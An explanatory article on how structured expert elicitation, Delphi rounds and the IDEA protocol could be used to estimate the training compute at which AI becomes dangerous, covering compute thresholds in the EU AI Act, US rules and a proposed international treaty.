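# Structured expert elicitation of the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous

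## Training compute, compute limits and the use of expert judgment

Structured expert elicitation is a planned procedure for having experts express their uncertainty as probabilities. Risk analysts use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in time, such as the amount of computation at which training an AI model starts to produce something dangerous. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would forbid training above a fixed amount of computation, which each agreement would have to specify. If the limit is too high, states will permit the models they wanted to prevent, and if it is too low, they will give up harmless and useful work and inspectors will have far more places to search.

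The unknown quantity is the danger-onset compute, the smallest amount of training compute with which developers could build a model that has a specified dangerous capability, using the algorithms available on a specified date.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, for speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

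For the language models of recent years a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. The factor of six arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to correct the parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That would take about 33,000 A100 chips a week at full speed.

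The best public record of these totals comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates the training compute of published models. It puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. The gap is a little over one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26. Its successor, Grok 4, had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

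There appears to be no public estimate of the training compute of 2026's closed frontier models. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the record for training compute, even though the summary links to polling data from July 2026. One more year of fivefold growth would put frontier scale (the training compute of the largest existing models) near 2.5 × 10^27, but this is an extrapolation that nobody outside the companies can check.

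Even the published compute figures are less certain than they appear. When a developer discloses a model's parameter count and the amount of training data, the estimate comes from multiplying them. Otherwise, Epoch AI often infers compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch gives no estimate for OpenAI's o1 and o3, "reasoning" models that do much extra computation while answering.

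There is also some disagreement about what to include in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on general data, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and is impractical to re-measure each time someone adapts a model. A recital of the EU's AI Act instead includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The choice can matter more than the 1% suggests, because enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite.

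### Why the law counts compute

Legislators care about the harm a model could do, and compute is a stand-in for that harm. The case for using it starts from scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as parameters, data and compute grow. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, though *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) adds that capability sometimes increases in surprising leaps.

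The other arguments for using training compute are practical. A developer can work out the total before training starts, but can test capabilities only once there is a model. An outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can verify the figure without seeing trade secrets. Universities and small firms can't afford enough operations to reach a high threshold, so it doesn't affect them.

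The main weakness of compute limits is that training compute is only loosely linked to danger, and the link shifts as better algorithms get more out of each operation. Some large models are harmless, while a small model trained for a narrow purpose may be harmful. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for harm to society, and recommend it only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination.

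Under Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

The usual threshold in the United States has been 10^26 operations, but its legal history is less stable. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models above that level, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with the same threshold, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which placed export controls on models above 10^26, but the Commerce Department announced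 in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The threshold remains in state law through California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes transparency duties on the largest developers.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that as of April 2025 about thirty public models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. None of the laws just described would have prohibited training any of these models.

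### From a filter to a limit

A compute threshold used as a filter can be misplaced without great damage. If it is too low, some companies fill in forms for harmless models. If it is somewhat too high, regulators may still catch a dangerous model by other means, such as tests before release. A threshold used as a prohibition has no second stage in which to correct such errors, so whoever sets it is making a claim, openly or not, about where the danger begins.

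*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the strict training limits from four proposals for international agreements, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Miotti and Wasil supported the lower figure early on in *Taking control* (2023), a plan for a global moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of tasks). They argued that such a system must not arrive before the world is confident of handling it, and that the vast majority of AI development needs far less compute than 10^24 FLOP. This shows that the limit would place little burden on most developers, but not that 10^24 is low enough or that 10^25 would be too high.

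The most detailed proposal comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. States would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no approval. The treaty would separately ban further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that exist before it takes effect, because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and nobody can recall those whose parameters are public.

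The treaty would also move any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips (a newer NVIDIA chip, about three times as fast as the A100) into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", and they ask readers to treat the numbers in the draft as guesses that need further study. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They chose 10^24 because it is just under the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24), which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, and because it leaves a buffer below the level at which they expect danger with current algorithms.

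This reasoning starts from models that have so far seemed harmless and subtracts a margin. It is a defensible way to be cautious, and the drafters think caution should win because the risk is extinction. But it doesn't establish whether the danger starts one order of magnitude above the limit or four, and a government that must forgo all training runs between the limit and that point will want to know. The same question would arise whenever the thresholds were revised. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change them immediately for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

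Negotiators cannot avoid the problem by setting a very low compute limit either. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. The times below assume that chips run at their rated speed. Real training runs reach perhaps half that speed, so they would take twice as long.

| Training compute | Where the figure appears | Time on 10,000 H100 chips at full speed |
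|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring begins in the draft of Scher and colleagues | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in the same draft and in *Taking control* | 28 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 12 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | Revoked US executive order; California's SB 53 | about 4 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | Highest of the four limits in Koopmanschap and Barten | about 3 years |

A hidden site that barely escapes satellite detection would take little more than a day to exceed a limit of 10^24, but months to exceed one of 10^26. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first enforcement task to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. An unnecessarily low limit makes enforcement harder, as well as preventing some research.

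### What experts said in 2024

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a September and October 2024 survey of experts about thresholds in general. Of the 379 experts invited, mostly from a network that advises the OECD on AI policy, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

The experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute. Of the survey's 98 statements, this one had the largest standard deviation (0.97), and its average was close to neutral (0.28). The experts did agree that compute should not by itself decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk (average 1.20). They leaned towards using it to pick out systems for further scrutiny (0.68), although private-sector experts averaged −0.17 and the rest 0.79. They leaned against a single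 compute threshold (−0.53). The statement that there should be at least two tiers drew the survey's highest share of "I don't know" answers, 13.7%.

Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than authoritative, and note that asking so much about thresholds may have given respondents the impression that thresholds are desirable. The results are also hard to use for setting a treaty limit, because the statements covered what thresholds should be like, who should set them and what should follow when a model exceeds one, but not the number of FLOP at which danger begins. The experts' disagreement over compute is therefore about policy. Two experts could both place the danger at 10^27 FLOP and still disagree on whether a law should mention compute.

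### From opinions to probabilities

When experts are asked about the level itself, they usually express their uncertainty as quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of a person's probability lies. Suppose an expert gives 10^26 FLOP as her 10% quantile for danger-onset compute and 10^28 as her 50% quantile, or median. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger begins below 10^26 and a 50% chance that it begins below 10^28. A government that trusted her and would accept a 10% risk could set its limit at 10^26. If it would accept only a 1% risk, it would need her 1% quantile, which is much harder to judge.

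Kumar and Manning used the same language to forecast something easier, the number of models that will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Their median is 165 and their 90% interval runs from 103 to 306, with a 5% chance that the number is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher.

Whether such statements deserve trust depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if it rains on three in ten of the days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Someone who states twenty 90% intervals should capture the truth about eighteen times, and if they capture it only eleven times, their intervals are too narrow. Judging calibration takes many settled questions. At the end of 2028 it will be possible to check whether the count of models fell inside Kumar and Manning's interval, but one result is weak evidence about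 their calibration, and no case has yet been settled for danger-onset compute.

Superforecasters are generalists who were among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. If asked in January whether a ceasefire will last until June, a superforecaster might look up how long earlier ceasefires lasted, answer 35%, and revise that figure as news comes in. They earn the title through their results on many such questions, and don't need to know how AI models are trained.

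A structured elicitation differs from an opinion survey in what it requires of both organisers and experts. The organisers have to write a question precise enough that two people who knew all the facts would give the same answer, and "when does AI become dangerous?" is too vague for that. Experts state their uncertainty as quantiles or probabilities, whereas an average agreement of 0.28 can't be read as a probability. They also record their reasons, whereas comments were optional in the 2024 survey. Without reasons, nobody can tell whether an expert who answers 10^26 and one who answers 10^30 disagree about the facts or had different dangers in mind.

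The organisers must also decide in advance how to combine the answers, because if they choose the rule after seeing the answers, they are in effect choosing the limit themselves. If three experts give medians of 10^25, 10^27 and 10^32 FLOP, the ordinary average is about 3 × 10^31, almost entirely because of the third answer. Averaging the exponents instead gives 10^28, and taking the middle answer gives 10^27. The choice of rule alone moves the result by more than four orders of magnitude.

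## Turning "dangerous" into a question with one answer

Decision analysts check the wording of a question with the clairvoyance test. They imagine a person who knows every measurable fact, past, present and future, but has no judgment of her own. The question passes if she could answer it without first asking what somebody meant by it. "Will Oslo be cold tomorrow?" fails, while "Will the thermometer at Oslo airport show less than 0 °C at noon tomorrow?" passes. An expert given a vague question may pick a meaning and answer, and then nobody knows which question she answered. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* therefore requires a well-defined question in every method of elicitation.

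The definition of danger-onset compute is more precise than "when does AI become dangerous?", but the clairvoyant would still need clarification. It doesn't specify the capability or the date, and the words "could build" leave several more choices open.

### What the clairvoyant would ask

The organisers must first specify the capability. A model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous, and so is one that can run an AI company's research without people, but there is no reason to expect both at the same training compute. The organisers must also decide whether to define the danger by what a model can do or by what happens in the world. That choice made a large difference in a survey at the end of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that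 superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, chiefly defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour. They gave only 3.75% to "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output exceeds its earlier peak by more than 15%. A forecaster can expect such systems to exist and still doubt that output will grow that fast, for instance because companies adopt them slowly. A training limit is meant to apply before anyone uses the model, so a definition by capability suits it better.

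A usable question also has to specify, before anyone answers, which test would demonstrate danger, what the pass mark is and who judges the result. When Anthropic applied its "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively passed the capability threshold that requires them. A commenter pointed this out under *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold. Another Manifold market, *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?*, is close to a question about the compute at which AI becomes dangerous. Its traders put more than half of their probability on 3 × 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. Its creator found Anthropic's documents confusing about which models qualified, and in November 2025 he settled on the later Claude Opus 4.5. He still could not close the market,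 because no credible figure for that model's training compute had appeared.

The date of the algorithms is the choice whose effect is easiest to calculate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on an older AI forecast, uses Epoch AI data by which algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If that rate holds for the dangerous capability too, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 3^t

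Moving the date two years later lowers the answer ninefold. An expert who thinks that developers would need 9 × 10^27 FLOP with the methods of January 2027 should answer 10^27 FLOP for January 2029. Over six years the factor is 729, almost three orders of magnitude.

Fixing the date creates another problem because nobody in 2027 will have practised on training runs a thousand times larger than the current ones. Tom Davidson dealt with this in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He counted an amount of compute as sufficient with 2020 algorithms if experts in 2020 could have used it to train general AI after about two to five years of experiments. This is sensible, but at a threefold gain per year, two to five years of ordinary progress would amount to a 9-fold to 243-fold gain. Whoever writes the question therefore has to specify whether the developers may invent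 methods in that time or only learn to use the old ones at a larger scale.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements made after the main training run can be worth five to twenty times more training compute, which would shift an answer by about one order of magnitude. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model may then have the capability with little training compute of its own, although someone had to train the large model first. If the organisers leave out the large model's training compute, experts who think of this route will give much lower answers.

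Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block them, so an expert who pictures the product as sold, with these safeguards, might think that no amount of compute makes it dangerous. For a treaty, it is safer to ask about the model without safeguards, since a thief who copies the parameters can remove the safeguards.

Finally, the clairvoyant would need to know how skilled and lucky the developers are, because two teams with the same compute will not produce equally capable models. Perhaps one team in a hundred could succeed with 10^27 FLOP, and half of teams with 10^28. Taken literally, "the smallest compute" is zero, because a programmer who filled in a model's parameters at random could in principle hit on dangerous ones without any training. So the question has to specify a probability of success. A government that wants to prevent even a single dangerous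 model should ask about the best team, and one that wants to know when such models will become common should ask about a typical team.

Under a strict form of the clairvoyance test, the clairvoyant knows only what future newspapers and instruments will record. She can say which models people built, but not how small a training run would have sufficed, because perhaps nobody tried one that small. *Review of SEE guidelines*, a comparison of published guidance on structured expert elicitation, lists five guidelines that recommend asking for observable quantities. One observable substitute is the smallest documented training compute of any model that has passed the test by a given date. The organisers could eventually check this figure, unlike danger-onset compute itself. But even that model may have used far more compute than necessary, so the substitute is likely to be too high, and a limit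 derived from it too permissive. The alternative is to let the clairvoyant know how training runs that nobody carried out would have ended, and to accept that no one could ever check the answers.

### One question written out

A question that settles these points might read as follows. The capability is only an example.

> On 1 January 2027 a team as skilled as the best at any AI company receives as many chips as it wants. It may use every training method that any company was using on that day. It has two years to learn to apply these methods at a larger scale, but may not add new ones. It then trains one model from scratch. Training compute includes all operations used to train this model, to generate data for it, and to train any other model whose output it learns from. After training, the team may spend six months adding tools and other enhancements. The model passes if it can replace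 the research staff of a leading AI company. For six months it runs on the company's research chips without safeguards or human help. In that time it must reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed test score by at least as much as the staff did in the six months before. Three judges, whom the organisers name in advance, decide whether it has passed. What is the smallest training compute, in FLOP, that would give the team an even chance of producing a model that passes?

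Two well-informed people would now be much more likely to have the same thing in mind, though a strict reader could object that "leading" and "as skilled as the best" are still somewhat vague.

Suppose the organisers had instead asked how much training compute it would take to automate AI research. An engineer answers 10^27 FLOP and an economist 9 × 10^28, a gap of almost two orders of magnitude, because they interpret the question differently. The engineer assumes the methods of January 2029 and a model with tools added after training. The economist assumes the methods of January 2027 and the bare model. Both think the tools are equivalent to ten times the compute, and both expect algorithms to become three times as efficient each year. The engineer's figure is therefore lower by a factor of ten for the tools and nine for the two years, which accounts for the whole difference. To the full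 question, which specifies 2027 methods and allows the tools, both would answer 9 × 10^27.

Two experts can also give the same number with different dates in mind, leading the organisers to report a consensus that doesn't exist.

The full question is precise, but it covers only one capability, one date and one kind of team. A treaty meant to prevent several dangers would need a question for each, and the lowest answers would determine the limit.

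### Fixed compute or fixed probability

The organisers can ask about an expert's uncertainty by fixing the compute and asking for a probability ("How likely is it that danger-onset compute is 10^26 FLOP or less?"), or by fixing the probability and asking for the compute ("Below what amount do you see a 10% chance that the danger begins?"). The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* describes a similar choice for a plant pest. Assessors can give a probability distribution for the number of pest populations that will enter the EU in a given period, or they can judge the probability that none will.

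If an expert is consistent, the two forms of the question are interchangeable. Let F(c) be her probability that danger-onset compute is at most c. If F(10^26) is 10%, her 10% quantile is 10^26, so answers in either form give points on the same rising curve.

The curve may level off below 100%, because there may be no amount of compute that would produce the capability with the algorithms of a fixed date. The organisers have to ask for that probability separately. Suppose an expert puts it at 20% and gives a median of 10^28 for the cases in which some amount suffices. Her overall probability that the danger begins by 10^28 is then half of 80%, or 40%. Her overall median is higher, at the 62.5% quantile of those cases, and she has no overall 90% quantile because her curve levels off at 80%. The correction is small at the low end, where an overall 10% corresponds to the 12.5% quantile of those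 cases. A rough figure for the probability that no amount suffices is therefore good enough for a government that wants a strict limit, but not for one that quotes the median.

People's forecasts are less consistent than the mathematics requires. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine-learning researchers, randomly assigns some respondents to estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others to estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that the 2,778 researchers who took part in the autumn 2023 survey gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164.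 Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years also tended to imply later dates than those who gave years for fixed probabilities.

The XPT's experts, as a group, gave contradictory forecasts. Hadshar reports that they gave a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but only a 10% chance of the same rate of growth by 2100 when the question didn't use the label "transformative AI". The period to 2100 includes the period to 2070, so the second probability cannot be lower than the first.

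Nobody appears to have run such a comparison for compute. If the pattern for dates carries over, experts who give probabilities at fixed amounts of compute will imply a higher danger-onset compute than experts who give quantiles. The limit would then depend partly on which form the organisers chose. The organisers can check for this by asking every expert in both forms, with half starting from each, and asking anyone whose answers conflict to reconsider.

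### The nearest attempts

In a structured elicitation, several experts answer a precise question under rules set in advance. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published one on the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous, though some published estimates have some of these features.

The most thorough is by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, constructed a probability distribution for the training compute of a transformative model, given the methods of 2020. She started from several biological comparisons, or anchors, such as the computation in a human lifetime or in the whole of evolution. She gave the most weight to a group of hypotheses that compare the model with the human brain and calculate

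training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second when working at human speed, which she centred on 10^16. P is the number of parameters, which she centred on about 3 × 10^14. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience the model needs before it is clear whether a change has made it better or worse. K × P^α is the number of these stretches of experience needed in training, with K and α estimated from evidence on how data needs grow with model size.

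Cotra named H as her biggest source of uncertainty and considered values from one second to several years plausible. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so H alone can change the result by more than seven orders of magnitude. Her medians for the group therefore range from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said the full distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

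Cotra also used her own judgment to set the weights on the anchors. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she put 90% on the anchors together and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low. That 10% partly serves as a share for "no amount suffices". She had two technical advisers but wrote that "my conclusions are my own". Her distribution therefore shows one careful person's uncertainty but not how much other experts would have differed from her.

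It also shows how much an estimate of the compute needed depends on the date it is made for. According to Astral Codex Ten, she assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, while later data give 200%, and this is the main reason her forecast of the arrival year was too late. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, progress of 30% a year divides the compute needed by about 5, and progress of 200% a year divides it by 729. The lowest median among her brain-based hypotheses, 10^31 FLOP, therefore falls to 2 × 10^30 at the 30% rate and 1.4 × 10^28 at the 200% rate.

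The XPT could have supplied the missing second opinions, but its organisers didn't ask how much compute a transformative model would need. They did ask for several other inputs to Cotra's model, including the price of chips, the cost of the largest training run and the gains in training efficiency on an image-recognition task. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into the model, she had to keep Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement, and the median year of arrival moved from 2050 to about 2090. She and her co-authors at the Forecasting Research Institute doubt that the participants would have accepted that distribution. They add that with a lower one, the superforecasters' inputs would still be compatible with very early dates, so the compute requirement could matter more than the inputs the organisers asked about.

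Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has also hosted questions on compute. *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (Aguirre, 2019) concerns the speed at which a system of human-level intelligence has to run, not its training compute.

Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* (2023) uses the right unit, FLOP. Forecasters estimate how many FLOP will go into the largest training run before the first year in which gross world product (the world's total economic output) grows by more than 30%. The estimate was the same in March and July 2025, but it has changed considerably since.

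| Date | Forecasters | Estimate (FLOP) | Range shown with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 7 | 1.5 × 10^29 | 6.9 × 10^27 to 1.6 × 10^31 |
| June 2026 | 8 | 5.5 × 10^30 | 4.1 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^39 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 1.9 × 10^30 | |

Between July 2025 and June 2026, the number of forecasters rose by one, the estimate by a factor of 37, and the upper end of the range by almost eight orders of magnitude. With so few forecasters, one newcomer or one change of mind can cause shifts this large, so they are weak evidence that expert opinion in general has changed.

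The answer would also be hard to use for a treaty, because it concerns the largest training run before an economic event, whereas a limit should be based on the smallest run that could produce a dangerous capability. On another Metaculus question, 67 forecasters estimate a gap of about five years between general AI and world economic growth above 25%. If the growth comes after the AI, and training runs keep getting five times larger each year, the largest run by then will be about 3,000 times the size of the one that produced the AI.

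By July 2026 the Metaculus question had a new title, *How many FLOP will be used in the largest ML training run*, which goes on to specify the first year in which gross world product "exceeds 30% of its peak". World output is above 30% of its peak in practically every year, so the title fails the clairvoyance test, although most forecasters will guess what it means.

### A precedent from climate science

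Climate scientists have already had to elicit thresholds that nobody could observe in time. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) questioned 52 experts between October 2005 and April 2006 about events such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and dieback of the Amazon rainforest. They used the fixed form, asking for the probability of each event under three ranges of warming between 2000 and 2200 (less than 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C, and more than 4 °C) rather than the warming at which it would begin. An equivalent for AI would ask for the probability that danger-onset compute lies below 10^25, 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP. Exact amounts would work better than ranges, because an expert given a range must also guess where in it the climate, or the model, will be.

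Kriegler and colleagues put much of their work into the definitions. They defined the Amazon event as the conversion of at least half of the forest's area to savannah, grassland or a more seasonal type of forest. The experts had to assume that people would clear no more than 20% of the forest, which separated the effect of warming from that of logging, just as "no safeguards" separates a model's capability from its owner's precautions. Ice sheets take centuries to melt, so the experts were asked about the moment when the change starts or becomes inevitable.

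The experts could also give imprecise answers. Each first said whether the event was more or less likely than not, then ruled out verbal descriptions of probability that did not fit, and finally gave a lower and an upper bound. A third of the intervals covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. Experts could decline to give numbers, and nine of the 52 gave none. The answers were coherent in one important respect, because all but one expert gave bounds that stayed level or rose with the warming.

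For warming of 2 to 4 °C, the combined answers gave a probability of at least 0.16 that one or more of five major changes would start, and for more than 4 °C, at least 0.56. These bounds are deliberately low to allow for doubt about how much weight each expert deserves. With equal weights, they were 0.36 and 0.69. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release, *The odds of tipping* (2009), presented the 0.16 as the scientists' estimate of a "one in six chance" and omitted "at least". A number for a compute limit could easily lose its qualifier in the same way before it reaches negotiators.

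Even this careful study left some ambiguity in its questions. The team changed the definition of the El Niño event during the final phase, when participants could revise their answers, and had to leave out one expert who had given probabilities only for the old version. The team also did not specify temperatures after 2200, which partly determine what happens to the ice sheets, so each expert had to assume their own. As a result, Kriegler and colleagues could not tell whether the high probabilities for Greenland reflected new worries about the ice or different assumptions about those temperatures.

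## Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol

Even when the question is precise, the organisers must decide how much the experts should influence one another. Experts who answer alone don't share what they know, but if they meet, the most senior or most talkative person may determine the group's estimate. The Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, is a compromise in which experts exchange arguments anonymously.

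The organisers send every expert the same briefing and questions. Each expert answers in private and gives reasons. The first round therefore records how far the experts differ before they see each other's answers, and no early speaker can influence the others.

A facilitator then removes the names and sends everyone a summary with the spread of answers, the main reasons for high and low values, and the outliers' arguments. Experts can't defer to a famous colleague because the answers are anonymous, and one expert with better evidence can persuade the others because everyone sees the reasons.

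Next, the experts revise their answers, again in private, so anyone who misread the question or overlooked a fact can correct their answer without embarrassment. The organisers repeat the cycle until they meet a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of rounds or a certain level of agreement. Choosing the rule in advance prevents them from continuing until they get an answer they like. But if the rule requires agreement, tired experts may give way just to finish.

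*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) estimates that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, with experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) applied the method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The team, led from the University of Queensland and MIT, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three online rounds in September, October and November 2025. The experts assessed 24 risks, including cyberattacks, false information and the concentration of power. Each expert assessed only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people covered each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

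After the first and second rounds, the researchers sent the experts histograms of the ratings, their anonymous comments and a summary of those comments. The new form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made keeping an answer easier than rethinking it.

Assuming no new safeguards, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%, and it fell to 12% assuming governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

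The experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% equalled it. This standard was met by 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers set no such standard for the probabilities of harm, and the experts still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe after three rounds. Their disagreement is discouraging for a treaty limit, which depends on a similar judgment about the low tail of danger-onset compute.

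Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. In any Delphi study, dropouts can increase measured agreement without anyone changing their mind. If seven of ten experts rate a risk 5 and three rate it 2, 70% are within one point of the median. If the three dissenters drop out, that figure rises to 100%.

A panel can become less accurate as its members come to agree. Suppose danger-onset compute is 10^28 FLOP, and three experts answer 10^25, 10^26 and 10^30. The average of their exponents is 27, one order of magnitude too low. If all three then settle on 10^26, they agree completely, but the error has doubled to two orders of magnitude. The organisers can measure the change in agreement from the answers in both rounds, but to measure the change in accuracy they also need the true value. The period that Saeri and colleagues asked about runs until September 2030, so it is too early to say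 how accurate their panel was. The researchers warn that specialists in AI risk may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

### A variant that does not require agreement

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first investigate the question and give private estimates. They then see how their estimates compare and discuss the differences with a facilitator. The facilitator asks them to question one another's evidence and clear up different readings of the question. Each expert then makes a second, final estimate in private. The organisers aggregate these final estimates with a formula, usually one that gives everyone equal weight.

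Unlike many Delphi studies, IDEA lets the experts talk directly, allows only one revision, and doesn't require consensus. Groups of five to nine people are large enough. Talking directly removes some of the protection of anonymity, so the experts make their final estimates in private again.

IDEA also has its own way of asking for a range. Applied to danger-onset compute, the four questions would be:

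1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The experts have to think about both extremes before they commit to a best guess. They also choose their own level of confidence. Earlier research found that this reduces overconfidence compared with asking everyone for, say, a 90% interval. To make the ranges comparable, the analyst stretches or shrinks each one to the same level:

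adjusted bound = best guess + (stated bound − best guess) × 90% ÷ stated confidence

Suppose an expert gives 10^26 FLOP as the lowest value, 10^29 as the highest and 10^27 as her best guess, and is 60% confident in the range. To convert this to a 90% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance between her best guess and each bound by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. Using exponents, the lower bound moves from 26 to 25.5 and the upper bound from 29 to 30, giving an interval from about 3 × 10^25 to 10^30 FLOP. The analyst has to work with exponents because the same calculation on the FLOP figures would give a negative lower bound. The stretched range is still only an approximation of what she believes, so she should see it and be able to correct it in the second round.

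### What averaging and discussion repaired

Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, tested the protocol on questions with known answers. The Australian Department of Defence was considering an aircraft, code-named Skua, that its forces had never flown, and needed forecasts of how many it would lose. In a typical question, experts estimated how many Skuas Australia would lose to inexperienced crews if a foreign air force lost a given number that way. The experts answered 17 such questions, along with test questions on related matters for which the researchers could look up the answers. Fourteen of the test questions counted towards the results.

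Twenty experts took part in both rounds, but the analysis included only nine of them. The other eleven had seen or already knew at least one of the answers. The questionnaire contained links to the sources with an instruction not to open them, and some experts misread the instruction.

In the first round, the average expert's 90% intervals contained the true value for only 5 of the 14 questions, or 36%. A well-calibrated expert's intervals would have contained it for 12 or 13. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise appeared to predict who did better, though nine experts are too few to settle that.

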